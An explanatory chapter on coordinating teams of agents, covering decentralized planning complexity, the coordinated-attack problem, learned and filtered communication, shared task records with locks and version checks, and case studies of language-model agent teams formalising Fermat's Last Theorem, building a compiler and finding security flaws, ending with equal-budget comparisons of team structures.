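The last row is a proven limit, so a better algorithm won't remove it. If the complexity classes EXP and NEXP are different, as most computer scientists believe, the worst cases take more than exponential time to solve. This holds even for two agents whose combined observations fully reveal the state. However, the result is about finding optimal policies in the worst case, and good policies for a particular task may be much easier to find.

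If messages are free, instant and reliable, a team of agents can act as one controller with all their sensors. Each agent sends every observation to all the others before anyone acts, so they all have the same history and can run the same program to arrive at the same joint action. If the combined observations reveal the state, the problem moves from the bottom row of the table to the top one, although the number of joint actions still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

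If each message reduces the agents' reward, the agents also have to work out which messages are worth sending. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004) found in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* that adding this kind of communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problem they studied. Independence between agents did make problems easier. If no agent's actions affect what the others observe or how their parts of the world change, and only the reward connects them, the problem is NP-complete, which is still hard but much less so than the general case.

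### When messages can get lost

Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They win if they attack together at dawn, but a general who attacks alone loses their army. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

In the coordinated-attack problem, general 1 sends general 2 an order to attack but can't be sure that it arrived. General 2 can send a confirmation, but then doesn't know whether that arrived, and may worry that general 1 won't attack. If general 1 confirms the confirmation, general 1 is again unsure whether the message arrived. No number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some exchange could, and take the one with the fewest messages. The sender of the last message attacks whether or not it arrives, because the sender can't tell the difference. The receiver must then attack in both cases too, or the sender would sometimes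 attack alone. The exchange would therefore work without the last message. Repeating the argument removes every message, which would mean that the generals could coordinate without communicating at all.

The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds one level, but no number of messages is enough to reach them all. Agents also can't gain common knowledge from messages that always arrive but may take any length of time. The joint commitments of Levesque and colleagues require mutual belief, which has the same endless structure, so agents with unreliable channels can only approximate such commitments.

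An approximation is often good enough. Suppose each messenger gets through 90% of the time. If general 1 sends one messenger and attacks regardless, the armies attack together 90% of the time and general 1 attacks alone 10% of the time. If general 1 waits for a confirmation, the armies attack together only 81% of the time and general 2 attacks alone 9% of the time, so the confirmation hardly reduces the danger of a lone attack. Sending three messengers with the same order and attacking regardless raises the chance of a joint attack to 99.9%.

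The delivery robots at the door avoid the problem because R1 does not need to know whether its "clear" signal arrived.

### Working with tentative results

Agents can also be designed to work with different and partly wrong information. In Lesser's "functionally accurate, cooperative" approach, described in *A Retrospective View of FA/C Distributed Problem Solving* (1991), agents produce tentative partial results from incomplete data, send them to one another and correct them as they go, without waiting for messages. Lesser contrasts this with the usual practice around 1980, which was to divide a task so that each agent had all the data it needed and hardly had to communicate. Tasks like tracking vehicles can't be divided that way.

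In Lesser's example, two agents track aircraft by sound in overlapping areas. Agent A receives data for times 1 to 7 and agent B for times 5 to 10. An aircraft flies through both areas, and its sound produces echoes that look like a second, "ghost" aircraft. Agent A's sensor picks up the real aircraft at times 1 to 3 but misses it at times 4 and 5, and picks up echoes at times 4 to 7. On its own, agent A would join the real detections and the echoes into one long ghost track. Agent B detects the real aircraft from time 5 onwards, but has too few points to be confident.

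When the agents exchange tracks, agent A sees that its first three points lead into agent B's track. It concludes that its sensor missed the aircraft, and fills in the aircraft's position at time 4, for which neither agent has data. The echoes can now be explained as coming from the real aircraft. Agent B gains a longer track and more confidence in it. Choosing the better of the two original maps would not have produced this answer, because agent A's map was wrong and agent B's covered only part of the route.

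The method needs fewer messages than sending raw data, leaves agents idle less often and tolerates some failures. But each agent has to do more work, because it must keep several competing explanations, judge how plausible they are and revise them when new results arrive. The approach suits tasks in which agents have large, related subproblems and can check one another's conclusions against their own data. Lesser also notes that it can lead agents to repeat one another's work or send important results too late, and that it makes it hard for them to tell when the team is finished. Partial global planning was partly a response to these problems.

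### Training together, acting apart

In reinforcement learning, agents improve their policies by trial and error, guided by rewards. Many methods for teams use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm adjusts the policies using every agent's observations and actions, and often the true state. After training, each agent acts on its own observations and any messages it receives.

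One common method learns a score for each of an agent's actions and combines the agents' scores into a team score that never falls when an individual score rises. Each agent can then pick its own highest-scoring action, and together these choices maximise the team score. But the method can't exactly represent a task in which two robots have to use different doors, because the north door is better for one robot only if the other goes south.

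Central training improves how agents use their information, but it gives them no new information when they act. In the two-signal task, agents without a channel could learn to follow their own signals and earn 0.64, but more training could not raise that score. With a one-bit channel, they could learn to share a signal and earn 0.80. The meaning of the bit would be arbitrary, so one team might learn to send 1 for option A and another to send 1 for option B. If a sender from the first team worked with a receiver from the second, the two would always choose different options and earn nothing.

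*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in learned protocols, which fit one set of tasks and partners and which people often can't interpret. Researchers have trained agents to work with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi, but those partners still share the same possible actions and rewards.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks*, argue that jointly trained messages are hard to add to teams that mix different language models, so they use a fixed message format. Each robot arm chooses its own action and reports it to a server, along with any constraint it puts on the others, such as needing exclusive use of an object. The server applies fixed rules and stops the arms whose actions conflict. On a sorting task in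 a confined space, this used less than one seventieth as much communication as free conversation, with a similar success rate. The server doesn't need all the information the arms have, but the designers must list the possible kinds of conflict in advance.

### Two halves of a map

Davidson and colleagues tested whether language models can combine their knowledge using their shared language, without a special protocol. They gave two agents maps of the same six-by-six maze, each with about half the cells hidden. Together the two maps showed everything. The agents could write whatever they liked, but they had to agree on each move, and the conversation could last at most 50 turns. The researchers tested 32 models, mostly from 2025, and also had each model solve the maze alone, first with the whole map and then with both half-maps.

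About half of the models solved the mazes almost perfectly when working alone with the full map. Around a third did significantly worse with two half-maps, and nearly all did worse again when they had to work with a copy of themselves. In pairs, GPT-5 agents solved 97% of the mazes, Grok 3 Mini 82%, o3 66%, GPT-4.1 23% and GPT-4.1 Mini 1%.

Each agent lacked only about 18 cells. If each had sent the other its map, both would have had the same information after two messages, and either could have found the route. Many of the smaller models never sent their maps and instead asked about one cell at a time.

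Other agents exchanged information but misunderstood it. In one run, a Grok 3 agent gave positions as row and column, and its partner read them as column and row. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are the same cells in either order, so the agents didn't notice the mistake. The first agent then concluded that a clear cell was a wall.

Results also depended on which agent spoke first. When o3 opened the conversation with GPT-4.1 Mini, the pair scored 0.77 on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer to it. When GPT-4.1 Mini opened, they scored 0.62, and o3 partly copied its partner's habit of discussing one move at a time. A single opening message from o3, which saw only its own half of the map, substantially improved the results of two weak agents that then continued without it. o3 helped less the later it joined the weak agents' conversation.

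Across 53 pairings, teams that agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps and merged them early scored higher (correlation 0.69). This analysis was observational, but its result fits the experiment with o3's opening message, which mostly established a system of coordinates.

The comparison between one agent and two was not entirely fair to the pairs. A single agent could review its complete route before submitting it, while a pair's move counted as soon as both agents agreed on it. The instructions also told all agents that the game was timed and that they should "hurry up", which may have discouraged them from starting with a long exchange of maps. Claude Sonnet 4 scored low partly because some of its pairs split up to explore separately. The instructions did not clearly forbid this, and the scoring program could not track it. The prompt in a follow-up, *Narrowing the Collaboration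 Gap, Probably* (2026), tells agents that they have enough information between them and do not need to explore.

The gap is also not inevitable, since GPT-5 pairs lost almost nothing on mazes of up to ten by ten cells. GPT-5's few recorded failures came from the scoring, not from wrong routes. The models that did badly are now old, so the study is better evidence about how conversations go wrong than about how often current models fail.

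### A planner with the wrong list

A central planner avoids mismatched maps by keeping only one, but every robot then depends on it. *DynaHMRC* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares its robot team with COHERENT, an earlier system in which one language model reads all the robots' observations and gives each robot its next command.

In one COHERENT run, a fixed robot arm, a mobile robot with an arm and a drone had 30 steps to find a book, a fork and a bar of soap and put them on a tray. By step 9, the planner's record of finished items contained the book and a tube of toothpaste, which was not on the list. After the soap arrived, the record had three items, and from step 19 to step 26 the planner kept telling the robots to wait or declaring the job complete. At step 27 it told the fixed arm to pick up the fork, but the arm reported that it knew of no fork nearby, and the run ended with the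 fork still missing. The robots followed the planner's instructions, so its one wrong entry idled all three for about a quarter of the run.

In DynaHMRC, each robot has its own language model and memory. The robots describe their abilities, propose ways to divide the work and vote for a leader. The leader's proposal guides the team, but each robot chooses its own actions from what it sees and what the others tell it. At fixed intervals the robots compare what they know, and the leader updates the plan. The table shows the share of tasks each system completed when both ran on GPT-4o.

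| Robots | COHERENT, fixed goal | DynaHMRC, fixed goal | COHERENT, goal changed midway | DynaHMRC, goal changed midway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 80% | 61% | 86% |
| 3 | 53% | 80% | 36% | 74% |
| 4 | 56% | 86% | 56% | 90% |

DynaHMRC did worse than COHERENT when a team of four suddenly lost its drone, completing 41% of the tasks against COHERENT's 52%. It also used about 1.8 times as many tokens in total, although each of its calls to the model was shorter. The two systems differ in their prompts and procedures as well as in who decides, so we can't tell from the table how much of DynaHMRC's gains elsewhere came from decentralising.

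DynaHMRC also keeps some central planning. In a version that ran on a small model trained for these tasks, removing the leader cut the success rate on fixed goals from 85% to 72%, and removing the periodic discussions cut it to 74%. The robots seem to need a common plan as well as their own view of the situation. Removing feedback on whether each robot's own actions had worked lowered the success rate most, to 52%.

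### Sending only what is likely to help

More messages do not always make agents better informed. In a search, a robot doesn't need to match its partner's choice, so a message helps only if it is more reliable than what the robot already knows. If a robot that is right 80% of the time follows a partner that is right 60% of the time, it does worse than if it had heard nothing.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CommCP*, studied communication between two simulated robots in 70 realistic indoor scenes. Each robot had three multiple-choice questions to answer, such as where a cushion was or whether the washing machine was on. Each knew the other's questions and could send answers or report objects that might help. A language model judged whether something the robot saw was its partner's target or likely to be near it, and gave a probability for that judgement. The robot sent the message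 only if the probability was above a threshold, which the researchers had set using scores from 20 other scenes. The probability had to exceed 60% of those scores for a possible target and 82% for a related object.

With this filter, the robots answered 68% of the questions correctly. Robots that explored by a simple rule and sent no messages took twice as long to reach 65%. The robots with the filter finished in 445 seconds on average, compared with 594 for those without messages. Without the filter, they did about as well as robots that used the same exploration method but sent no messages. Unfiltered messages led one robot to the wrong room in search of a red bear cushion, and in teams of three they lowered the success rate early in the search.

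Zhang and colleagues also had robots report randomly chosen objects instead of the likeliest ones. These teams succeeded about as often as teams that sent no messages, which suggests that the filter helped by choosing relevant messages, not just by sending fewer. The judging model had only 8 billion parameters, and a stronger one might need less filtering. The threshold applies to the model's confidence, so a confident mistake can still get through.

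### One wrong picture or several different ones

The two-signal example shows when a team should act on the same information. If both agents follow agent 1's signal, they are either both right or both wrong, whereas if each follows its own signal, it is more common for one to be right and the other wrong.

| | Both right | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow one signal | 80% | 0% | 20% |
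| Each follows its own | 64% | 32% | 4% |

Suppose two agents act on signals that are each right 80% of the time. One shared signal is better if both agents have to be right, as when they must agree on a move in a maze, because two independent signals are both right only 64% of the time. Separate signals are better if one right agent is enough, as when any robot may find a missing fork, because at least one signal is right 96% of the time. More generally, if the team earns 1 when both agents are right and v when only one is, separate signals earn 0.64 + 0.32v on average and a shared signal earns 0.80, so separate signals are better whenever v is above 0.5.

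Agents can waste effort when they know different things. Yu and colleagues saw drones remind a robot arm to place a bowl that was already on the tray, and a mobile robot put an object within a fixed arm's reach and then pick it up again, interfering with the arm's attempt to grasp it. In the three settings with a fixed team of four, DynaHMRC's robots had more conflicting actions per run than COHERENT's (1.0 to 1.9, against about 0.9). But averaged over all the settings, DynaHMRC's robots made about half as many repeat visits to places they had already searched.

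Agents with separate pictures can also catch mistakes. When their two signals disagree, they know that one is wrong and can look again before acting. If a second look always settles the disagreement, the team is right 96% of the time and needs the extra look in only 32% of cases. Agents with a single shared signal get no such warning, so they would need the extra look in 80% of cases to do as well. In one maze, a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent insisted that a cell on its own map was a wall, but corrected itself when its Grok 3 Mini partner pointed out that the map the Gemini agent had sent showed a path there. COHERENT's planner had no second list to compare with its own.

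Disagreement is a useful warning only if the agents make different mistakes. Davidson and colleagues found that the odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between two copies of the same model than between different models. Copies may misunderstand each other less, but they may also misread the same things in the same way. If the two signals were always wrong together, the agents would never disagree, and comparing them would leave the team at 0.80.

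## Coordinating through a shared record

Agents that know different things can also put what they know in one place. In a shared record, such as a task list, a database or a code repository, one agent writes an entry and any other agent can read it later. The writer doesn't need to know which agents will read the entry, and the reader doesn't need to be running when the writer adds it. A thousand agents need a thousand connections to one store, compared with 499,500 channels if every pair exchanged messages. But agents see an entry only if they look for it, it may be out of date by the time they act on it, and two agents may try to change it at once.

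### From blackboards to task lists

The idea goes back to Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program that researchers at Carnegie Mellon built in the 1970s. Its specialist modules for syllables, words and phrases communicated only by reading and writing guesses on a shared data structure called the blackboard. Suppose a sound is unclear, and the word module writes two guesses, "four" and "door". A module for word sequences finds "open the" just before them and raises the rating of "door". After each change, a scheduler identified the modules that could use the new entries and ran the most promising one.

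Each module depended only on the format of the entries, so the designers could add or remove one without rewriting the others. Knowledge was spread over many modules, but one scheduler decided which one ran next. In Lesser and Corkill's network experiment, each copy of Hearsay-II had its own blackboard.

Teams of language-model agents use simpler records. *Claude Code Swarms* describes coding teams that share a task list showing which tasks depend on which. When an agent finishes a task, the tasks that were waiting for it become available, and idle agents pick their next task themselves. Agents can also message one another directly.

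Checking the record too often adds overhead. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that queried the system 30 times a second, and in one run it received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

### Claiming a task

Suppose task 12 on a list is free, and agents A and B are both looking for work.

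| Second | Agent A | Agent B | Entry for task 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the entry | | Free |
| 2 | | Reads the entry | Free |
| 3 | Writes "A" | | A |
| 4 | | Writes "B" | B |

B has overwritten A's claim without knowing it, which database engineers call a lost update. Both agents now work on task 12. A lock prevents this by letting only one agent at a time use the entry:

1. A asks for the lock on task 12. If another agent has it, A waits.
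2. A reads the entry and, if the task is free, writes its name.
3. A releases the lock and starts work.
4. When the work is done, A takes the lock again, records the result and releases it.

B gets the lock second, reads "A" and chooses another task.

The lock lasts only a moment, but A's name in the entry acts as a longer lock on the task. If A crashes, task 12 stays claimed and everything that depends on it waits. The usual remedy is to let claims expire. With a limit of 30 minutes, a crashed agent delays its task by at most half an hour, but an agent that needs 40 minutes loses its claim while it is still working, and a second agent starts the same task. Agents can avoid this by renewing their claims every few minutes. The store should also check that an agent's claim is still valid before accepting its result, or a slow agent may overwrite the work of its replacement.

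Agents can also hold the short lock for too long. Suppose one lock covers the whole list, and each agent works for w minutes, then holds the lock for h minutes while it reads the list and chooses its next task. The team can finish at most one task every h minutes, which is the output of (w + h)/h agents that never wait. If w is 10 and h is 5, a team of any size does the work of at most three such agents.

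Cursor, which makes a coding tool, described this problem in January 2026. Its agents had equal status and claimed tasks through one shared file with a lock. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. By this formula, each agent needed the lock for a third to a half of its working cycle. Some agents also forgot to release the lock, crashed while holding it, or changed the file without taking it. Agents can change the file without the lock only when the lock is a rule in their instructions and the store doesn't enforce it.

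Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency, in which agents take no lock and the store checks for changes when they write. Each entry has a version number:

1. A reads the entry for task 12 and its version number, say 7.
2. A decides to take the task.
3. A asks the store to write its name only if the version is still 7.
4. The store compares and writes in a single step. If the version is still 7, it makes the change and sets the version to 8. Otherwise it rejects the change, and A has to read the entry again.

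If B also read version 7 but writes later, the store rejects B's claim. No agent waits, and an agent that crashes before writing leaves nothing behind. Claims need an expiry time with this method too, because an agent can crash after writing one.

Agents coordinating this way may need several attempts to claim a task. Ten agents that choose at random among ten free tasks pick 6.5 different ones on average, so three or four of them have to choose again. If they all try to claim the first free task on the list, only one succeeds in each round, and they need 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 attempts to claim the ten tasks. Copies of one model are prone to making the same choice, as happened with the 18 agents that chose the same branch name. Telling each agent to start at a different point in the list would avoid most of the collisions.

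An agent that fails to claim a task can try again in seconds, but retrying can take much longer when the agent has already done the work. This can happen with Git, the standard system for sharing code. Each agent edits its own copy, and if the main branch has changed in the meantime, Git rejects the agent's changes until the agent combines them with the newer version. Git flags changes to the same lines but misses other kinds of conflict. If agent A renames a function while agent B, in another file, writes code that calls it by its old name, Git accepts both changes and the program breaks.

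A version check also covers only the entry that the agent is writing. Suppose two agents share a budget of 100 and each records its spending in its own entry. Both see that nobody has spent anything, and each spends 60. Neither entry changed between reading and writing, so the store accepts both writes, and the team has spent 120. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that served different users and shared things such as a budget or a group food order. In all four environments, the groups did worse than a single agent serving everyone. For the food orders, blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than running them again.

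### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Dozens of Claude agents formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem between 7 and 17 August 2026, writing out every step in Lean, a language that a computer can check. Anthropic published the result in September. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995.

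In the first attempts, the agents made some progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved the work to Prove2Me (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a platform whose shared record is a graph of mathematical statements. An agent can prove a statement outright or prove that it follows from several smaller ones that are still open. Lean checks the argument, and the smaller statements become new entries that any agent can take. Once agents have proved all of them, the platform marks the larger statement as proved, and so on up to the final theorem.

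Nobody can edit a statement or a proof after submitting it, so an agent that finds a mistake in a statement has to post a corrected version as a new entry. This rules out lost updates. Two agents that prove the same statement waste effort but don't damage each other's work.

Separating statements from proofs also removed the need to queue changes. When a file changes, Lean has to recheck every file that depends on it, even if only a proof changed. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier large teams therefore merged changes into the main branch one at a time, which became their bottleneck. On Prove2Me, other files depend only on the statement, so a new proof doesn't force Lean to recheck them.

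The run took 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens, and produced 13 million lines of Lean. People wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem, although a researcher occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon. The agents decided how to split each statement and used the graph to see what was ready. They proved about 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof, so less than 3% went unused. This figure excludes attempts the agents abandoned.

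False statements could have been far more disruptive, because no agent can prove one and everything that depends on it has to wait. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, reports that other agents usually checked a statement before any agent worked on it. On the last day, one reviewer passed a false lemma because it had reasoned through a case instead of computing it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample before any agent had started a proof. Two days earlier, agents found a false statement at 10:10 a.m., and by 12:54 they had corrected it and proved the whole branch above it.

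Agents also sometimes relied on old readings of the record. Three minutes after the platform had marked the final theorem as proved, one agent still listed it as open because it had last checked before the change. It decided to query the entry again before drawing any conclusion, a step that a version check would have required.

Prove2Me checks each entry separately, so it can miss circular proofs. If one agent proves A from B and another proves B from A, both arguments are valid, but nobody has proved either statement. Anthropic therefore planned to recheck the whole proof from source, including a test that the graph contained no loops. Checking merged plans for deadlock uses the same kind of test.

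### A thousand agents in 28.7 hours

In November, Anthropic repeated the task without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. The team of 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first team, and produced a proof one seventh as long (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*).

The team started with 60 statements to prove, the one-line final theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. It also received the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the first team had proved. One agent was the lead, and the other 999 were helpers. Anthropic told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and ask if a task was unclear. An automatic program reminded the lead 19 times how much time was left and encouraged it to keep going.

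The team shared two records, a database and a Git repository. The agents claimed tasks, exchanged notes and logged finished work in the database, whose transactions handle simultaneous writes safely. They put their proofs in the repository, where each agent had its own branch and a grader checked what reached the main branch. Each agent had its own virtual machine. When Anthropic had earlier tried running teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

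The November run was faster, but it is hard to say how much the way the team worked contributed. The model was newer, the team was at least ten times as large, and it started with 59 milestones that set out the top-level division the first team had to work out for itself. The second team used fewer tokens because its proof was shorter. Per line, it used more than twice as many output tokens, about 1,080 compared with 460.

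The totals also suggest that the helpers were often idle. Two billion tokens from a thousand agents over 28.7 hours come to about 70,000 per agent per hour. Even if the first team had 99 agents, each of them wrote about 230,000 an hour. The helpers probably spent more of their time waiting for tasks or for Lean to finish, although the models may also differ in speed and the first team's agents may have started subagents.

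A good shared record and a large team were not enough without a capable model. According to 拆机笔记's Chinese column *AI30小时搞定费马大定理形式化，学数学还有用吗？* (2026), 1,000 agents running Claude Opus 5.5 completed 26% of the same task in 18 hours and then more or less stalled.

### Why proofs are easy to divide

In Brafman and Domshlak's terms, a statement is public and its proof is private. An agent that uses a lemma needs to know exactly what the lemma says, which Lean's notation states precisely, but not how another agent proved it. One agent can therefore write a 7,000-line proof without affecting the others, and Lean can check the proof without anyone reading it. If every piece passes and the graph has no loops, the whole proof is correct.

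Software rarely divides this cleanly. A function can pass its tests and still be too slow for the rest of the program, or handle an unusual input differently from how another agent expected. Someone has to test the parts together, and fixing a problem may mean changing parts that were already finished.

Formalisation still needs coordination over what the statements should be. Chen and colleagues warn that several agents may formalise the same lemma in incompatible ways and be unable to use each other's versions. Lean also doesn't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of another system in which only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful to the original. On Prove2Me, people therefore check the final goal, the definitions and a list of milestones before work starts, and agents can add whatever lemmas they need in between. The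 59 milestones played a similar role for the November team.

Small teams can do large projects this way. Six agents on Prove2Me formalised a textbook in 13 days, writing 151,000 lines on two consumer subscriptions that cost about $400. An earlier team used 30,000 agents and a central merge queue to write 130,000 lines for another textbook in a week, at an estimated cost of $100,000. These figures don't show how much Prove2Me itself saved, because the projects used different books and model generations, and subscription prices are not comparable with metered ones.

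### Who plans when everyone can write

Optimistic concurrency made Cursor's team of agents simpler and more robust, but with no hierarchy, the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor then separated the roles. Planners explored the code, created tasks, and could start further planners for particular areas. Workers each completed a task and added the result to the shared code without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, another agent judged whether to continue. Cursor reported that hundreds of workers could add to the same branch with few conflicts, and that one team wrote over a million lines of a web browser in about a week.

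In February 2026, Anthropic used 16 agents with no lead to build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. *Agent Teams That Ship* reports that the agents used 2,000 sessions and 2 billion tokens, and that the compiler could build a version of Linux that starts on three types of processor. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to the Git repository. If two agents added the same file, Git accepted the first and the other agent had to choose a different task.

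*Agent Teams*, a guide to this way of working, describes the loop that keeps such agents running. Whenever a session ends, a script starts a new one, which reads the repository to find the current state of the project. The user can stop the whole team by killing the scripts. Restarting is easy because the project's state is in the repository, but any claim file left by a killed agent still needs to be cleared.

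The compiler team worked well while there were many separate tests to fix. But building Linux was a single large task, and all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. The claim files didn't help, because nobody had divided the task into parts that agents could claim. Anthropic solved this by compiling most of the Linux files with an existing compiler and a random selection with the new one, so that different agents found different bugs. The test program thus divided the work, which a planner would otherwise have done.

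Dividing the work mattered less in the August 2026 experiment with 45 agents. The team looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own machine, the same instructions and access to a forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. With the model Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned to a part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

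The team's lead is smaller than it looks. About half of its flaws were outside the core code that the independent agents had to search, and within the core code the two methods found roughly as many flaws per token. Both methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so the forum mainly changed where agents looked. Agents on the forum built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. An agent that missed a flaw didn't delay the others.

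Anthropic also gave teams a forum and a shared repository and asked them to build a computer game, whose parts depend on one another. Teams of 80 agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but merged few of them. Teams running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

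The table classifies the projects by who planned and who carried out the work.

| Project | Who plans | Who executes | Shared record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, first design | Each agent for itself | The same agents | One file, with locks and later version checks |
| Cursor, second design | Planners | Workers | Tasks and code |
| C compiler | Each agent for itself | The same 16 agents | Git repository with claim files |
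| Search for security flaws | Each agent for itself | The same 45 agents | Forum |
| Fermat, August | All the agents, with occasional priorities from a researcher | The same agents | Graph of statements |
| Fermat, November | The lead, starting from given milestones | 999 helpers | Database and Git repository |

The August Fermat team is the hardest to classify as centralised or distributed. Its agents planned separately, as in the compiler project, but every split they made became part of one joint plan that all of them could read. No agent had to hold that plan in its own context or send it to the others.

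## Comparing team structures under an equal budget

Anthropic's team of research agents did much better than a single agent, but it also used far more tokens. To measure the effect of team structure, researchers have to give the team and the single agent the same resources. The largest such comparison began as a December 2025 preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), describes 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure, all tested with the same instructions, tools and computing budget.

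The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The six benchmarks were:

- **Finance-Agent:** 50 questions for an entry-level financial analyst, which typically take an expert 15 to 30 minutes each.
- **BrowseComp-Plus:** 100 questions whose answers have to be pieced together from several websites.
- **Workbench:** 100 office tasks, such as managing email and calendars, with 16 tools.
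- **PlanCraft:** 100 tasks of crafting an object in the game Minecraft.
- **SWE-bench Verified:** 20 real bugs in software projects.
- **Terminal-Bench:** 20 tasks on a computer's command line.

### Five structures

In the table below, n is the number of agents (or workers, if there is an orchestrator) and k is the number of steps each takes (per round, if the team works in rounds). The formulas show how the numbers grow and are not exact counts.

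| Structure | How it works | Model calls | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything in sequence | k | 0 |
| Independent | The agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers | nk + 1 | 1 |
| Decentralised | The agents debate for d rounds and agree on an answer | dnk + 1 | dn |
| Centralised | An orchestrator directs the workers for r rounds | rnk + r | rn |
| Hybrid | As centralised, plus p rounds in which workers send one another m requests | rnk + r + p | rn + pm |

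The decentralised teams had three agents, three rounds and three steps per round, so they could make about 28 model calls and send 9 messages. The centralised teams had three workers and up to five rounds of three steps, so they could make about 50 calls and send 15 messages. In the independent teams, the final step only joined the answers together, without comparing them or taking a vote. This makes them a weak version of an independent team, because even a simple majority vote could have removed some errors.

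### Where teams gained and lost

The table shows the single agent's average score on each benchmark and how much higher or lower the teams scored, as a percentage of that score.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | 0.318 | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
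| Software bugs | 0.522 | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Command line | 0.344 | +1.7% | −6.5% | −19.2% |
| Crafting | 0.568 | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

Hybrid teams did slightly better than the other teams on crafting and software bugs, but still worse than a single agent (−39.1% and −2.1%, respectively). In *CooperBench* (2026), another comparison at equal total workload, cooperating coding agents did much worse than a single agent.

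Averaged over all the benchmarks and team structures, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. This average combines a large gain on one benchmark, financial analysis, with losses on most of the others. Without financial analysis, teams did about 15% worse on average, if every benchmark and structure counts equally.

Kim and colleagues looked at records of individual runs to explain the difference. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe (six blocks of diorite in a two-by-three grid), moved the diorite to the grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe takes one step, and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's job was necessary. The team used much of its budget on messages about the other two.

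On the financial questions, a single agent searched for news of a merger, then looked at company filings, and ran several more searches without finding enough information. In a centralised team, one worker researched the regulatory news, another the filings and a third the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. The three jobs don't depend on one another, so the workers had little to coordinate until the end.

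The crafting result depends partly on how the orchestrator divided the plan. An orchestrator that gave the whole wall to one worker would have needed one handover instead of three. The experiment fixed the team structure in advance, whereas the lead agents in products like Claude Code can do a small job themselves. The 50.3% loss therefore came from dividing a task that should stay whole, and a lead that recognises such tasks can avoid most of it.

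Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in centralised teams on the web-browsing questions. For all three companies' models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored higher than a strong orchestrator with weak workers: 0.21 against 0.19 for OpenAI, 0.42 against 0.37 for Anthropic and 0.23 against 0.18 for Google. The gaps are only two to five questions out of 100, so they are weak evidence that the workers' ability matters more than the orchestrator's.

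### What was equal

Kim and colleagues define overhead as the extra turns a team takes, as a percentage of the single agent's turns, where a turn is one exchange of reasoning and response. If T is the number of turns,

overhead = (T for the team − T for the single agent) / T for the single agent.

A centralised team took 27.7 turns on average and a single agent 7.2, so the overhead is 20.5/7.2, or 285%.

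| Structure | Turns | Overhead | Success rate | Total tokens (single agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 0.466 | 1 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 0.370 | 1.3 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 0.477 | 2.9 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 0.463 | 3.1 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 0.452 | 4.8 |

Such large overheads are possible under an equal budget because the researchers matched reasoning tokens rather than turns. They gave every structure about 4,800 tokens per task on average. A single agent could spend about 670 of these on each turn, while a hybrid team had to spread them over 44 turns, at about 110 each. The researchers attribute the teams' losses to this split, which leaves too few tokens per turn for difficult steps.

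However, the structures did not use the same total number of tokens. The last column of the table shows token use, calculated by dividing each structure's success rate by its successes per token. Centralised and decentralised teams used about three times as many tokens as a single agent, probably because their agents also have to read messages and repeated background. That ratio is at the lower end of the range Anthropic reports for its own systems.

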